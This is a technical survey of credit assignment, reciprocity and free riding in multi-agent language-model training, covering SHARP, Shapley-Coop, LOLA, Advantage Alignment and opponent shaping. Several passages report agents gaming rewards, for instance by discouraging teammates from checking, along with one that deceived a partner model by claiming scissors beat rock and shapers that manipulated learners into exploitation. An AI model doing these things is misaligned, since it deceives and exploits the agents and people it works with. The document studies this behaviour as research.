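The experiment supports giving agents individual credit, but it did not include a comparison with leave-one-out credit, which would also penalize the agent that made a wrong claim. The two rules differ when two agents report the same true finding. Leave-one-out gives neither agent any credit, while the Shapley value gives each agent half.

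### What SHARP measures

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), is the most direct attempt to train language-model teams with credit described as Shapley-based. A planner breaks a question into subtasks and calls workers, which search the web or use other tools. One model with 8 billion parameters plays every role. Each agent's reward is

$$0.9\,R_{\text{team}}+0.9\,R_{\text{credit}}+0.1\,R_{\text{tools}},$$

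where $R_{\text{team}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{tools}}$ measures whether the agent's tool calls were valid. The trainer then compares this reward with the same agent's rewards in other rollouts, using a separate mean and standard deviation for each agent.

For worker $m$ in rollout $\tau$, the credit term is

$$\text{credit}_m = R_{\text{team}}(\tau)-R_{\text{team}}(\tau^{\setminus m}),$$

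where $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the same rollout with that worker's contribution masked. This is leave-one-out credit. It uses one coalition, the rest of the team, and doesn't average over any others. In the running example, it would give each of two workers 0.2 instead of 0.4. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes SHARP as sampling Shapley values at a cost that grows combinatorially, but the published formula needs only one masked rollout per worker. (The label is used loosely elsewhere too. Zhang and colleagues call the influence credit in Dr. MAMR Shapley-inspired, though it averages over similar steps, not coalitions.)

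Leave-one-out credit could have been an improvement, since it doesn't over-reward redundant workers. If the masked result were independent of what the worker wrote, as CCPO's separately sampled solo answers are, it would be a baseline, and the credit term would double the weight on the team's success.

The mask removes only the worker's own text and leaves the other agents' messages unchanged, including those they wrote after reading it. If a worker finds a date and the planner repeats it in a later subtask, the date is still there after masking, so the team still succeeds and the worker gets no credit for finding it. The subtracted term therefore depends on what the worker did, so it isn't a baseline, and subtracting it changes the objective.

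The new objective can reward a worker for making itself hard to replace. Suppose a worker can report its finding in either of two ways:

| | Team succeeds | Succeeds with the worker masked | Worker's reward, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates check and repeat the finding | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Worker tells them not to bother checking | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.35 |

The second way is worse for the team but much better for the worker. The published results don't show that SHARP's workers learned to do this. The problem can't arise in the two published examples, because each has a single worker and the planner rewrites the final answer after the masking.

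One of those examples shows a different limitation: no method of dividing credit can correct an error in the score being divided. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties didn't exist yet, so the team answered that there was no formal party. The benchmark's answer was "Democratic-Republican", which the planner gave when the worker's report was masked. The worker therefore received a credit of $-1$ for a historically accurate report.

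### The planner's credit

The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with every negative credit replaced by zero:

$$R_{\text{credit, planner}}=\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\max(\text{credit}_m,0),$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of workers it called and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. This term makes no distinction between calling a useless worker and calling a harmful one, so only the team reward discourages the planner from causing harm.

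Dropping the negative values also rewards the planner for luck. Suppose the team succeeds half the time with or without a certain worker, and the two results are independent. The worker's credit is $+1$ a quarter of the time, $-1$ a quarter of the time and otherwise zero. It averages zero, but with the negative values dropped, the planner's credit averages $0.25\lambda$. A planner that answers alone has no workers' credits to average, so this term can favour calling a worker that contributes nothing.

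Another side effect arises because the masked rollout keeps what the planner writes before calling a worker. If the planner writes down what it already knows, the masked team is more likely to succeed, which lowers the worker's credit and, with it, the planner's.

### SHARP's results

The closest comparison is with MATPO, which trains a planner and workers on the team's result alone:

| Score (%) | MATPO | SHARP |
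|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

The average gain is 1.75 points, or about 6% in relative terms. The paper's headline gains of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over other multi-agent systems are also relative, and are measured against the average of several baselines, some of them untrained. The largest gain over MATPO is 3.76 points on MuSiQue, or about seven or eight of the 200 test questions.

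On MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00% without the credit term, 47.60% when only the planner received it, 48.00% when only the workers did, and 50.76% when both did. The gain from giving it to both was more than twice the sum of the separate gains. However, 47.00% is also MATPO's score, and it isn't clear whether the run without the credit term kept SHARP's tool reward and separate normalisation for each agent. Feng and colleagues found that separate normalisation can raise scores by several points on its own. The SHARP paper doesn't test real Shapley values, so it offers no evidence about whether averaging over coalitions would help.

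SHARP raised the share of worker calls with positive credit (useful calls) from 11.03% to 12.96% and lowered the share with negative credit (harmful calls) from 5.48% to 4.40%. Both changes are improvements, but SHARP trains agents to increase this same credit, so the measure isn't an independent test of cooperation.

About 83% of calls made no difference to the result, both before and after training. The workers behind those calls weren't necessarily idle, because two workers that both find the answer each get zero credit, as does a worker whose finding is preserved in another agent's text.

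Masking every worker roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

### A proposal that regenerates the later messages

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove agents that would avoid SHARP's leftover text. The trainer replays a rollout up to the removed agent's first message, and the remaining agents generate the rest again. Averaging over $M$ random orders of $n$ agents would take about $Mn$ such runs. The paper reports no experiments.

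For successful rollouts, the trainer would divide each agent's Shapley value among its messages. If agent $i$ wrote $k_i$ messages, message $t$ would get

$$r_{i,t}=\phi_i\left(\frac{1}{k_i}+\lambda\,(s_{i,t}-\bar s_i)\right),$$

where a judge labels the message $s_{i,t}=+1$, 0 or $-1$ according to whether it furthered the agent's overall contribution, and $\bar s_i$ is the agent's average label. The messages' rewards add up to $\phi_i$.

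The $1/k_i$ factor could bring back the bias that Zhang and colleagues found in ReMA. With equal labels and a share of 0.4, an agent that wrote two messages would get 0.2 for each, and one that wrote eight would get 0.05 for each. If the trainer updates each message using only its own reward, contributions with fewer messages are reinforced more strongly. In ReMA, failures partly offset this bias, but the formula here applies only to successes.

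When the team fails, the trainer would search for the first message that put the team off course and train the agent to prefer a better alternative. The proposed binary search finds that message with few checks, but it works reliably only if the team stays off course afterwards. The proposal is also meant to reward teammates who repair mistakes, and a successful repair could lead the search to the wrong message.

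The Shapley value can give an agent substantial credit for duplicating a teammate's work, because it also counts the orders in which the agent joins before the teammate. The second worker in the running example gets 0.4, twice the 0.2 it adds. Yang and colleagues also state that such duplication earns almost no credit, but that is true only when the agent joins after the teammate.

### Negotiating payments

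In the methods so far, the trainer divides the credit. In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), language models with separate interests instead negotiate payments among themselves, without any training. Before acting, each agent is instructed to consider whether its plan would help or harm the others and to propose a payment. Afterwards, the agents estimate their contributions and bargain over the final division.

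Payments like these can remove an incentive to free ride. In the costly game, an agent that idles beside a worker would lose 0.1 by working, while its partner would gain 0.2. If the partner offers it a payment between 0.1 and 0.2 in return for work, both agents do better. Unlike the sharing rules in Holmstrom's theorem, the payment depends on what the agent did, not only on the team's result.

The simplest test was an escape room. One agent could pull a lever that lowered its own reward by 1 but let the other escape and earn 10. The fair division gives each agent 4.5, so the one that escapes should transfer 5.5 to the other. Models without negotiation failed, and ordinary negotiation worked only some of the time. When Hua and colleagues added only the reasoning before the task, the agents cooperated but often divided the reward unfairly. With the full method, each agent received close to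 4.5.

The worked example uses the correct calculation, but the formula printed for the final stage gives a different answer. The formula uses the loss from removing an agent from the full team as that agent's contribution to every coalition, so it reduces to leave-one-out credit. Removing either agent from the escape room loses the whole net gain of 9, so each would receive a credit of 9.

In a second game, four heroes fought a boss. Attacking earned an agent 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the boss's attacks earned only 0.5. Over three games at the easiest level, agents that negotiated in the ordinary way absorbed 300 points of damage by drawing attacks, while agents using the full method absorbed 5,100. The divisions the full-method agents agreed on were within three percentage points of the expected ones at every level. But the expected divisions match each agent's share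 of all the damage dealt, healed and absorbed, not Shapley values calculated by removing agents, so the test shows that the models could agree on a division close to a simple tally.

The last test used a simulated software company with six roles and two small projects. Most of the shares the agents agreed on fell within or near a range based on each role's code, decisions, documents and fixes, but some were well outside it. On one project, the chief technology officer received 25% against a range of 5% to 12%, and the programmer received 25% against a range of 31% to 47%. On the other, the programmer asked for 40% and told the others that no app would exist without it, then settled for 35%. Agents that argue for their own shares can gain credit through persuasion as well as work.

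None of these tests shows whether agents that learn from their own payoffs would keep such agreements. An agent that has already escaped with 10 earns more by keeping all of it than by paying the 5.5 it owes, unless something enforces the payment or the two agents will meet again.

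## Training for reciprocity when agents have separate interests

If two agents will meet again, each can protect an agreement by refusing to cooperate with a partner that breaks it. Training each agent on its own reward rarely produces this kind of reciprocity. *Opponent shaping* makes it more likely by training an agent to account for how its actions change what other agents learn.

### Why ordinary policy gradients learn to defect

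The usual test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose to cooperate or defect in round after round. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use these payoffs, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

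Defecting always earns more in a single round, but over many rounds cooperating can earn more if the partner reciprocates. Suppose the partner always cooperates after the agent has cooperated, but only with probability $x$ after it has defected. One defection earns the agent an extra 2 now. If the agent then goes back to cooperating, it loses $3(1-x)$ on average in the next round. With each later round discounted by a factor of 0.9, defecting raises the agent's total reward unless $x$ is below about 0.26, so the partner has to punish roughly three in four defections to deter them.

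An untrained partner doesn't punish defection. If it cooperates half the time regardless of what happened before, the agent earns an average of 3 per round by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. The policy gradient therefore pushes both agents to defect. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating never earns more than defecting.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of small agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Agents that followed their own policy gradients averaged −1.98. The gradients were exact, without sampling noise, so a better baseline could not have helped. The agents failed to cooperate because an ordinary update treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, although the partner is learning too.

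### LOLA: anticipating the partner's next update

Foerster and colleagues' alternative, LOLA, has each agent maximise the payoff it would get after its partner's next learning step. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the two agents' expected payoffs, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ their parameters. Agent 1 assumes that its partner will take an ordinary gradient step, $\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, where $\eta$ is the partner's step size. For small steps, agent 1's own update is then

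$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2,$$

where $\delta$ is its step size. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second multiplies how much a change in the partner would affect agent 1 by how much agent 1 can influence the direction of that change.

In the repeated game, agent 1 gains if its partner cooperates more. The extra term is positive when agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate after its partner has cooperated, because the partner then gains more from cooperating and learns to do so. The term is negative when agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate after a defection, since that reduces the partner's gain from cooperating. These two effects push agent 1 towards *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

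With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. With gradients estimated from sampled games, they averaged −1.17. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, both did better than two ordinary learners would have, but the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the learner got −1.54.

Anticipating a partner's learning isn't cooperative in itself. In a single round of the costly game, agent 1 works with probability $p$. A rise in its partner's probability of working is worth $0.6-0.4p$ to agent 1 per unit, while a rise in $p$ lowers the partner's gain from working by 0.4 per unit. If the agents adjust these probabilities directly, LOLA's extra term is

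$$-0.4\,\eta\,(0.6-0.4p),$$

which is always negative. LOLA would push agent 1 to idle so that its partner learned to do the work. Shaping produces reciprocity only if an agent can respond to what its partner did earlier.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) finds that LOLA agents cooperate when they anticipate a few of their partner's learning steps but not when they anticipate many. With many steps, each agent tries to force the other into an unequal deal, and both end up with low payoffs. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because each assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner that won't try to shape it in return.

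LOLA also needs the partner's parameters and payoffs. An agent can fit a model of the partner's policy instead, but this works less well. In a game where agents should collect only coins of their own colour, LOLA agents did so about 80% of the time with the true parameters and 60% with a fitted model. LOLA is impractical for language models because, as Piche and colleagues point out, its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

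### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, avoid second derivatives by using a simpler assumption, that the partner learns to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. Agent 1 can then make a partner's action more common by ensuring that the partner does well after taking it. Agent 1 has reason to do this for actions that benefited it, and the opposite for actions that hurt it.

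Let $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ be the two agents' advantages in round $t$. Working through this assumption, and dropping a normalising term, Duque and colleagues replace agent 1's advantage with

$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The sum covers agent 1's earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting most.

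Take $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose only the previous round matters. If agent 1 had an advantage of −1 in that round, the factor in front of $A^2_t$ is $0.9\times0.9\times(-1)=-0.81$. If it had an advantage of +1, the factor is +0.81. Now let agent 1 choose between an action that gives its partner 2 at a cost of 0.5 to itself and one that does the reverse:

| Agent 1's action | $A^1_t$ | $A^2_t$ | Credit after a loss of −1 | Credit after a gain of +1 |
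|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps its partner | −0.5 | +2 | −2.12 | +1.12 |
| Harms its partner | +0.5 | −2 | +2.12 | −1.12 |

An ordinary policy gradient would discourage helping in both cases. Advantage Alignment discourages it more strongly after the loss and encourages it after the gain.

The added term resembles partial altruism, except that the weight on the partner's payoff changes with how agent 1 has been doing and turns negative after losses.

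Agent 1's own payoff is a reasonable guide to its partner's behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. When both agents act at random, the average payoff is 2.25. Agent 1 gets 3 or 5 if its partner cooperates and 0 or 1 if its partner defects, so its advantage is positive in the first case and negative in the second. Small networks that Duque and colleagues trained in this way learned something close to tit-for-tat.

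The added term changes the expected update, unlike a baseline, because $A^2_t$ depends on agent 1's current action. Duque and colleagues prove that the term vanishes wherever neither agent could gain by changing its policy alone. Mutual defection is such a point, so the term has to take effect before the agents settle there.

### Three games for language models

Piche and colleagues adapted this method to language models and tested it on three two-player games of ten rounds each. One is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and the actions renamed A and B, so that a model can't simply recall the game.

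In *Split No-Comm*, the agents divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and at least one kind is worth more to one agent than to the other. Both agents know all the values. Each agent says how many of each item it wants, and if the claims exceed the supply, the items are split in proportion to the claims. The pair does best if every item goes to whoever values it more, but each agent gains by claiming everything.

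*Trust-and-Split* adds private information and conversation. The agents divide ten coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages, claim coins, and then see each other's hands and claims. If both are honest and let the winner take all the coins, each averages 50 per round. If both claim everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5.

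For a baseline, Piche and colleagues run $K$ complete games from the same random seed, so that each round has the same hands or item values in all of them. If $G^{(k)}_t$ is an agent's discounted reward from round $t$ onwards in game $k$, its advantage is

$$A^{(k)}_t=G^{(k)}_t-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k}G^{(m)}_t .$$

This is a group-relative estimate that leaves out the game's own result. The conversations still differ, but luck with the hands or values cancels out.

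### Greedy agents, cooperators and reciprocators

When each agent was trained on its own reward with this baseline, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out fairly cooperative and drifted towards defection. In the two splitting games, Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before settling into it, while Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

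Rewarding each agent with the sum of both payoffs produced cooperators that earned 49.9 each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. But when paired with agents trained on their own reward, these cooperators earned 17.5 and their partners 50.6. An agent that claimed all ten coins whenever it had the winning hand, and none otherwise, would average 25 against a defector, so the cooperators probably claimed fewer than ten even when the coins were worth more to them.

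Advantage Alignment did less well than the summed reward among its own kind but much better against defectors. These are average rewards per round for Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, with the partner's reward in brackets where it differs:

| | With its own kind | With a cooperator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Split No-Comm** | | | |
| Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 134.0 (102.7) | 82.0 (86.5) |
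| Fixed cooperator | about 128 | about 128 | 68.3 (141.7) |
| Fixed defector | 82.5 | 141.7 (68.3) | 82.5 |
| **Trust-and-Split** | | | |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 (37.1) | 26.2 (30.0) |
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 (50.6) |
| Own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 (17.5) | 27.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against a defector, they lost only the first round, before they had a reason to retaliate.

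They also partly exploited unconditional cooperators in both splitting games. In Split No-Comm they earned 134.0 against these partners, when honest cooperation would have earned them about 128. An agent's update still includes its own advantage, and a partner that never retaliates gives it little reason to hold back. Reciprocity learned this way protects an agent from defectors but still lets it exploit a trusting partner.

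Simply telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce reliable cooperation in the splitting games.

### What a new learner gains from each partner

Piche and colleagues then froze one agent and trained a new one against it, rewarding the new agent only for its own payoff. Against GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to profit at its partner's expense after about 50 training steps. Sometimes it did so by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, the new agent also began to exploit its partner, after about 150 steps.

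The new agent learned to cooperate when it played against frozen agents trained with Advantage Alignment. Its reward and training rule were the same as before, but these agents retaliated against greedy play, so cooperating earned it more reward. Reciprocity can therefore remove a partner's incentive to free ride even if somebody else trains that partner, something the trainer cannot do directly by adjusting its own reward scheme.

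### What the baseline does and what the added term does

The ablations test three parts of the method separately. One of them is a store of the agent's earlier versions, which serve as its partners in half the training games. These are average rewards over three runs:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
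| Without grouping by seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| *For comparison: greedy play* | 1.00 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Without the alignment term, each agent's own reward favoured greed, and the agents became greedy in every run of every game, even with the seed-grouped baseline.

Without the grouping, Trust-and-Split agents scored 27.0, close to the 27.5 of the agents that had learned to be greedy, but they did so because they had hardly changed from the untrained model. In this game, the alignment term determined what the agents learned, but whether they learned at all depended on the baseline.

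In an ordinary policy gradient, a baseline affects only the noise in the update. Advantage Alignment also multiplies the partner's advantage by the agent's past advantages, so the baseline for the agent's past results affects the expected update too. Raising that baseline makes more rounds count as losses, and the agent then learns to be less helpful.

This could matter in Trust-and-Split. When both agents cooperate, the one with the losing hand earns 0 in that round and the other earns 100. If returns are compared with an average over all games, a run of bad hands looks like a loss, and the alignment term would discourage the agent from helping a partner that did nothing wrong. Comparing games with the same hands avoids this. Grouping by seed made little difference in Split No-Comm, where the items are worth the same in total to both agents. So some of the damage in Trust-and-Split may come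 from misplaced retaliation as well as noise, but the ablation can't separate the two.

Training agents with earlier versions of themselves mattered most in Split No-Comm, where agents paired only with their current selves became greedy. Runs without the alignment term also used earlier versions as partners, but this wasn't enough by itself.

### Failed runs and what the method requires

In each splitting game, two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended with greedy play, which explains much of the shortfall in the averages. If the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46 out of 50. In the prisoner's dilemma, one run was unstable.

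Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities a model used when generating text and those the trainer calculated for the same text. The mismatch distorted the updates, and the models stopped following the required format. These runs are therefore not evidence that greed was the better choice under the modified update.

The method also failed to transfer to Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters. With the settings chosen for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Nobody retuned the settings for Olmo, so this shows that the method is fragile but not that it can't work there. The original version for small networks also calls for caution, because *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left it out of a tournament for not passing reproduction checks.

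If the strength $\beta$ of the alignment term is too small, agents turn greedy. If it is too large, an agent can increase the term by doing badly itself, because the product of its own negative past advantage and its partner's negative advantage is positive. Two agents could then learn to harm each other at their own expense. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably prevented greed, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

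Training also requires the partner's rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need them. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by having an agent estimate its partner's payoff from its own value function with the two agents' actions swapped. The agent learns one policy from its own value plus this estimate and another from its own value minus the estimate, and switches between them according to how cooperative its partner has been. A single such agent could lead ordinary learners to cooperate. The approach assumes that the game is much the same for both agents.

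Morri and colleagues consider only two players, partly because a defection then has only one possible source. With more than two agents, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) multiplies an agent's past advantages by the sum of the other agents' current advantages. The past advantages don't identify who caused a loss. One free rider in a team of five could therefore make an agent less helpful towards the three teammates that cooperated, unless the agent's policy learns some other way to tell them from the free rider.

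### Credit for changing another learner

Advantage Alignment derives an agent's influence from an assumption about how its partner chooses. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* measures that influence by letting the partner learn during the rollout. The learning-aware agent plays a batch of $B$ games in parallel against an ordinary learner. The learner updates its policy after each batch, while the learning-aware agent updates its own only after several batches. The learning-aware agent can remember earlier batches, so it can respond to changes in the learner's policy.

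An action in one game now has two kinds of effect. It changes the rewards in the rest of that game, and it slightly changes the partner's next update, which affects all $B$ games in every later batch. The paper proves that an action in game $b$ should get the credit

$$\frac{1}{B}\,(\text{reward in the rest of game } b)+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}(\text{later rewards in sequence } b'),$$

where a sequence is one of the $B$ parallel series of games. The trainer adds up the resulting updates over the batch instead of averaging them, since each action has only a small effect on the partner's update.

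Suppose there are ten parallel games, and cooperating in one of them costs the agent 1 there. The partner becomes slightly more cooperative, which raises the agent's later reward by 0.2 in each of the ten sequences. The total effect is $-1+10\times0.2=+1$, so cooperating was worthwhile. Different credit rules give:

| Credit for cooperating | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-aware rule | $-1/10+0.2$ | +0.1 |
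| Current game at full weight | $-1+0.2$ | −0.8 |
| Later rewards from the same sequence only | $-1+0.2$ | −0.8 |

The learning-aware result is the total effect averaged over the batch. The second row corresponds to M-FOS, an earlier shaping method, and the third to an ordinary policy gradient over the whole sequence. Both results have the wrong sign, and more rollouts wouldn't change that.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with the correct rule cooperated with each other, while agents trained with either alternative defected. The cooperating agents needed both ordinary learners and other learning-aware agents as partners. Ordinary learners gave them a reason to move away from mutual defection, because an agent can gain by teaching such a learner to cooperate. Other learning-aware agents resisted one-sided deals, which pushed both sides towards cooperation. Groups made up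 only of learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection.

The agents took more advantage of ordinary learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, they encouraged the learners to cooperate early on and exploited them later. In a two-player version of Clean Up, they got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning but divided it more evenly with a learning-aware partner. The ordinary learners still earned more than they did with agents trained with the other rules, because there was less pollution and the two players attacked each other less often.

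### Cooperation from a wider range of partners

Ordinary policy gradients don't always lead to defection. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on their own reward with a standard algorithm and got cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma by changing only the partners. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The agent had to work out from the 100 rounds of play what sort of partner it faced.

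Agents defected if they trained only with another learner or were told who their partner was. An agent that must identify its partner learns to adapt during the game, and Weis and colleagues found that other agents can then influence it. When a new agent trained against an adaptable agent whose own training had been frozen, it learned to push that agent into an unequal deal. When two agents with this skill trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

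Piche and colleagues' store of earlier versions did not have this effect without the alignment term, probably because an agent that is becoming greedier fills the store with partners much like itself. Random strategies include some that reward cooperation and some that don't. The game and models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Whether defecting raises an agent's own reward depends on how its partners respond. The trainer chooses some of those partners, so training can produce different behaviour even when the reward and the baseline stay the same.

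### Shaping as exploitation

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used shaping to gain at a partner's expense. Its method, ShapeLLM, trains one language model as a *shaper*. The partner updates after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updates only after five episodes. The shaper receives the last round and a count of each outcome so far, and it maximises its total reward across the five episodes.

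| Average reward per round | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited its partner in the strict sense. It cooperated at first, then gradually stopped while its partner continued. The partner learned to keep cooperating for a tenth of the 1.00 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past play didn't have the same effect, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the exploitation.

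Chicken is the closest of these games to the costly game, since each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced how often it gave way, and its partner learned to give way instead. LOLA's extra term would push an agent to idle in the costly game for the same reason.

In Stag Hunt, both players do best by cooperating and neither gains by exploiting the other, so the same method helped both. The method also led to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper an additional reward for mutual cooperation. The shaper then earned 5.88, including the additional reward, and its partner earned 2.86. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated while its partner defected. Even an agent that can influence its partner's learning may tolerate a free rider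 if its reward counts both agents' payoffs equally.

These experiments used a 2-billion-parameter model that chose each move with a single token, so they don't show how well shaping works through conversation.

Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, produced both behaviours in one agent. It trains a small network to decide how the agent should update its policy after each match, using only the agent's own observations and payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, by the end of 50 matches an ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds with a DUOS agent that cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the agent using its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the changes in the agent's policy over time had led the learner to cooperate.

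Two copies of the DUOS agent, by contrast, both cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end, partly because of how Lee and colleagues assigned credit during training. The agent received its own payoff when it played an ordinary learner, but in the 40% of training it spent playing a copy of itself, each copy received the average of the two payoffs.

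## Testing a trained team for free riding

An agent that contributes little may be lazy, may be following its incentives, or may be leaving a job to a teammate that has it covered. All three can look the same in a transcript. A trainer can tell them apart by changing the team and running it again:

1. Train a single agent on the same budget and compare its score with the team's.
2. Remove each member in turn, or replace it with one that always idles or always works.
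3. Remove members in pairs.
4. Give each member new partners, including some that always cooperate, some that always act selfishly and some that are still learning.

The trainer should record each agent's effort and reward as well as the team's result.

### Comparing the team with one agent

If a single agent does as well as the team on the same compute budget, the extra members add nothing, whatever the reason. The budgets have to match because a team usually makes more model calls.

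*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with an executor alone. Both had the same number of model calls for improving their prompts, and the model's weights stayed fixed. On 134 household tasks in a text game, the team solved 76.9% and the single agent 75.4%, but the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The executor accounted for all of the measured gain, although the planner ran 537 times and the critic 163 times. The results differed on only 16 tasks, nine of them in the team's favour, so the team could still have a true advantage of several points.

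Results from other comparisons conflict. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents match or beat teams when both get the same number of thinking tokens. *PACE* (2026), a review of such comparisons, includes one in which two team designs beat repeated sampling from one model by 1.3 and 2.7 points.

These comparisons mostly concern untrained teams, and joint training can greatly affect how a team performs. In Zhao and colleagues' route-finding task, a small model solved 5% of problems alone. Two agents trained separately solved 16% as a team, while two trained together solved 96%. Swapping the jointly trained agents' roles cut success to 6%. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence of complementary skills, but a team with one worker and one idler would also fail after a swap, because the idler would then have the worker's job.

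Diminishing returns in larger teams don't show that any agent is idling either. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits a curve in which $N$ agents are worth $N^t$ agents working without losses. The exponent $t$ is between 0.49 and 0.90 for human groups but at most 0.13 for debating language models, so eight models are worth at most 1.3. The paper links the models' losses to redundancy and explicitly doesn't claim that they come from social loafing, the human tendency to try less hard in a group.

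### Replacing one member at a time

Removing an idle member shows whether the team needs it. Replacing it with an agent that works can also show why it was idle. Suppose agent 1 works and agent 2 idles in the two-agent example, and the trainer makes agent 2 work:

| Penalty for working | Change in agent 2's reward | Change in the pair's total | Why agent 2 idled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | Lazy agent |
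| 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | Free riding by incentive |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | Efficient division of labour |

In the last case, training agent 2 to work would make the pair worse off. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a collection of tests for multi-agent learning, includes a similar case in the Clean Up game. Three trained agents join four that keep the river clean whatever the others do. The group does best if the trained agents only eat apples, so they lower the score if they clean anyway.

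A backup can also look idle on an ordinary sample of tasks. If a reviewer catches a serious error once in 50 runs, removing the reviewer changes about two results in 100. The trainer should therefore include tasks that require the backup.

Asking a language model to predict what would happen without an agent takes less computation than removing the agent, but the predictions can be unreliable. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictions with real removals on planning tasks in a Minecraft-based environment. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, and most of the errors were predictions of success where the team failed.

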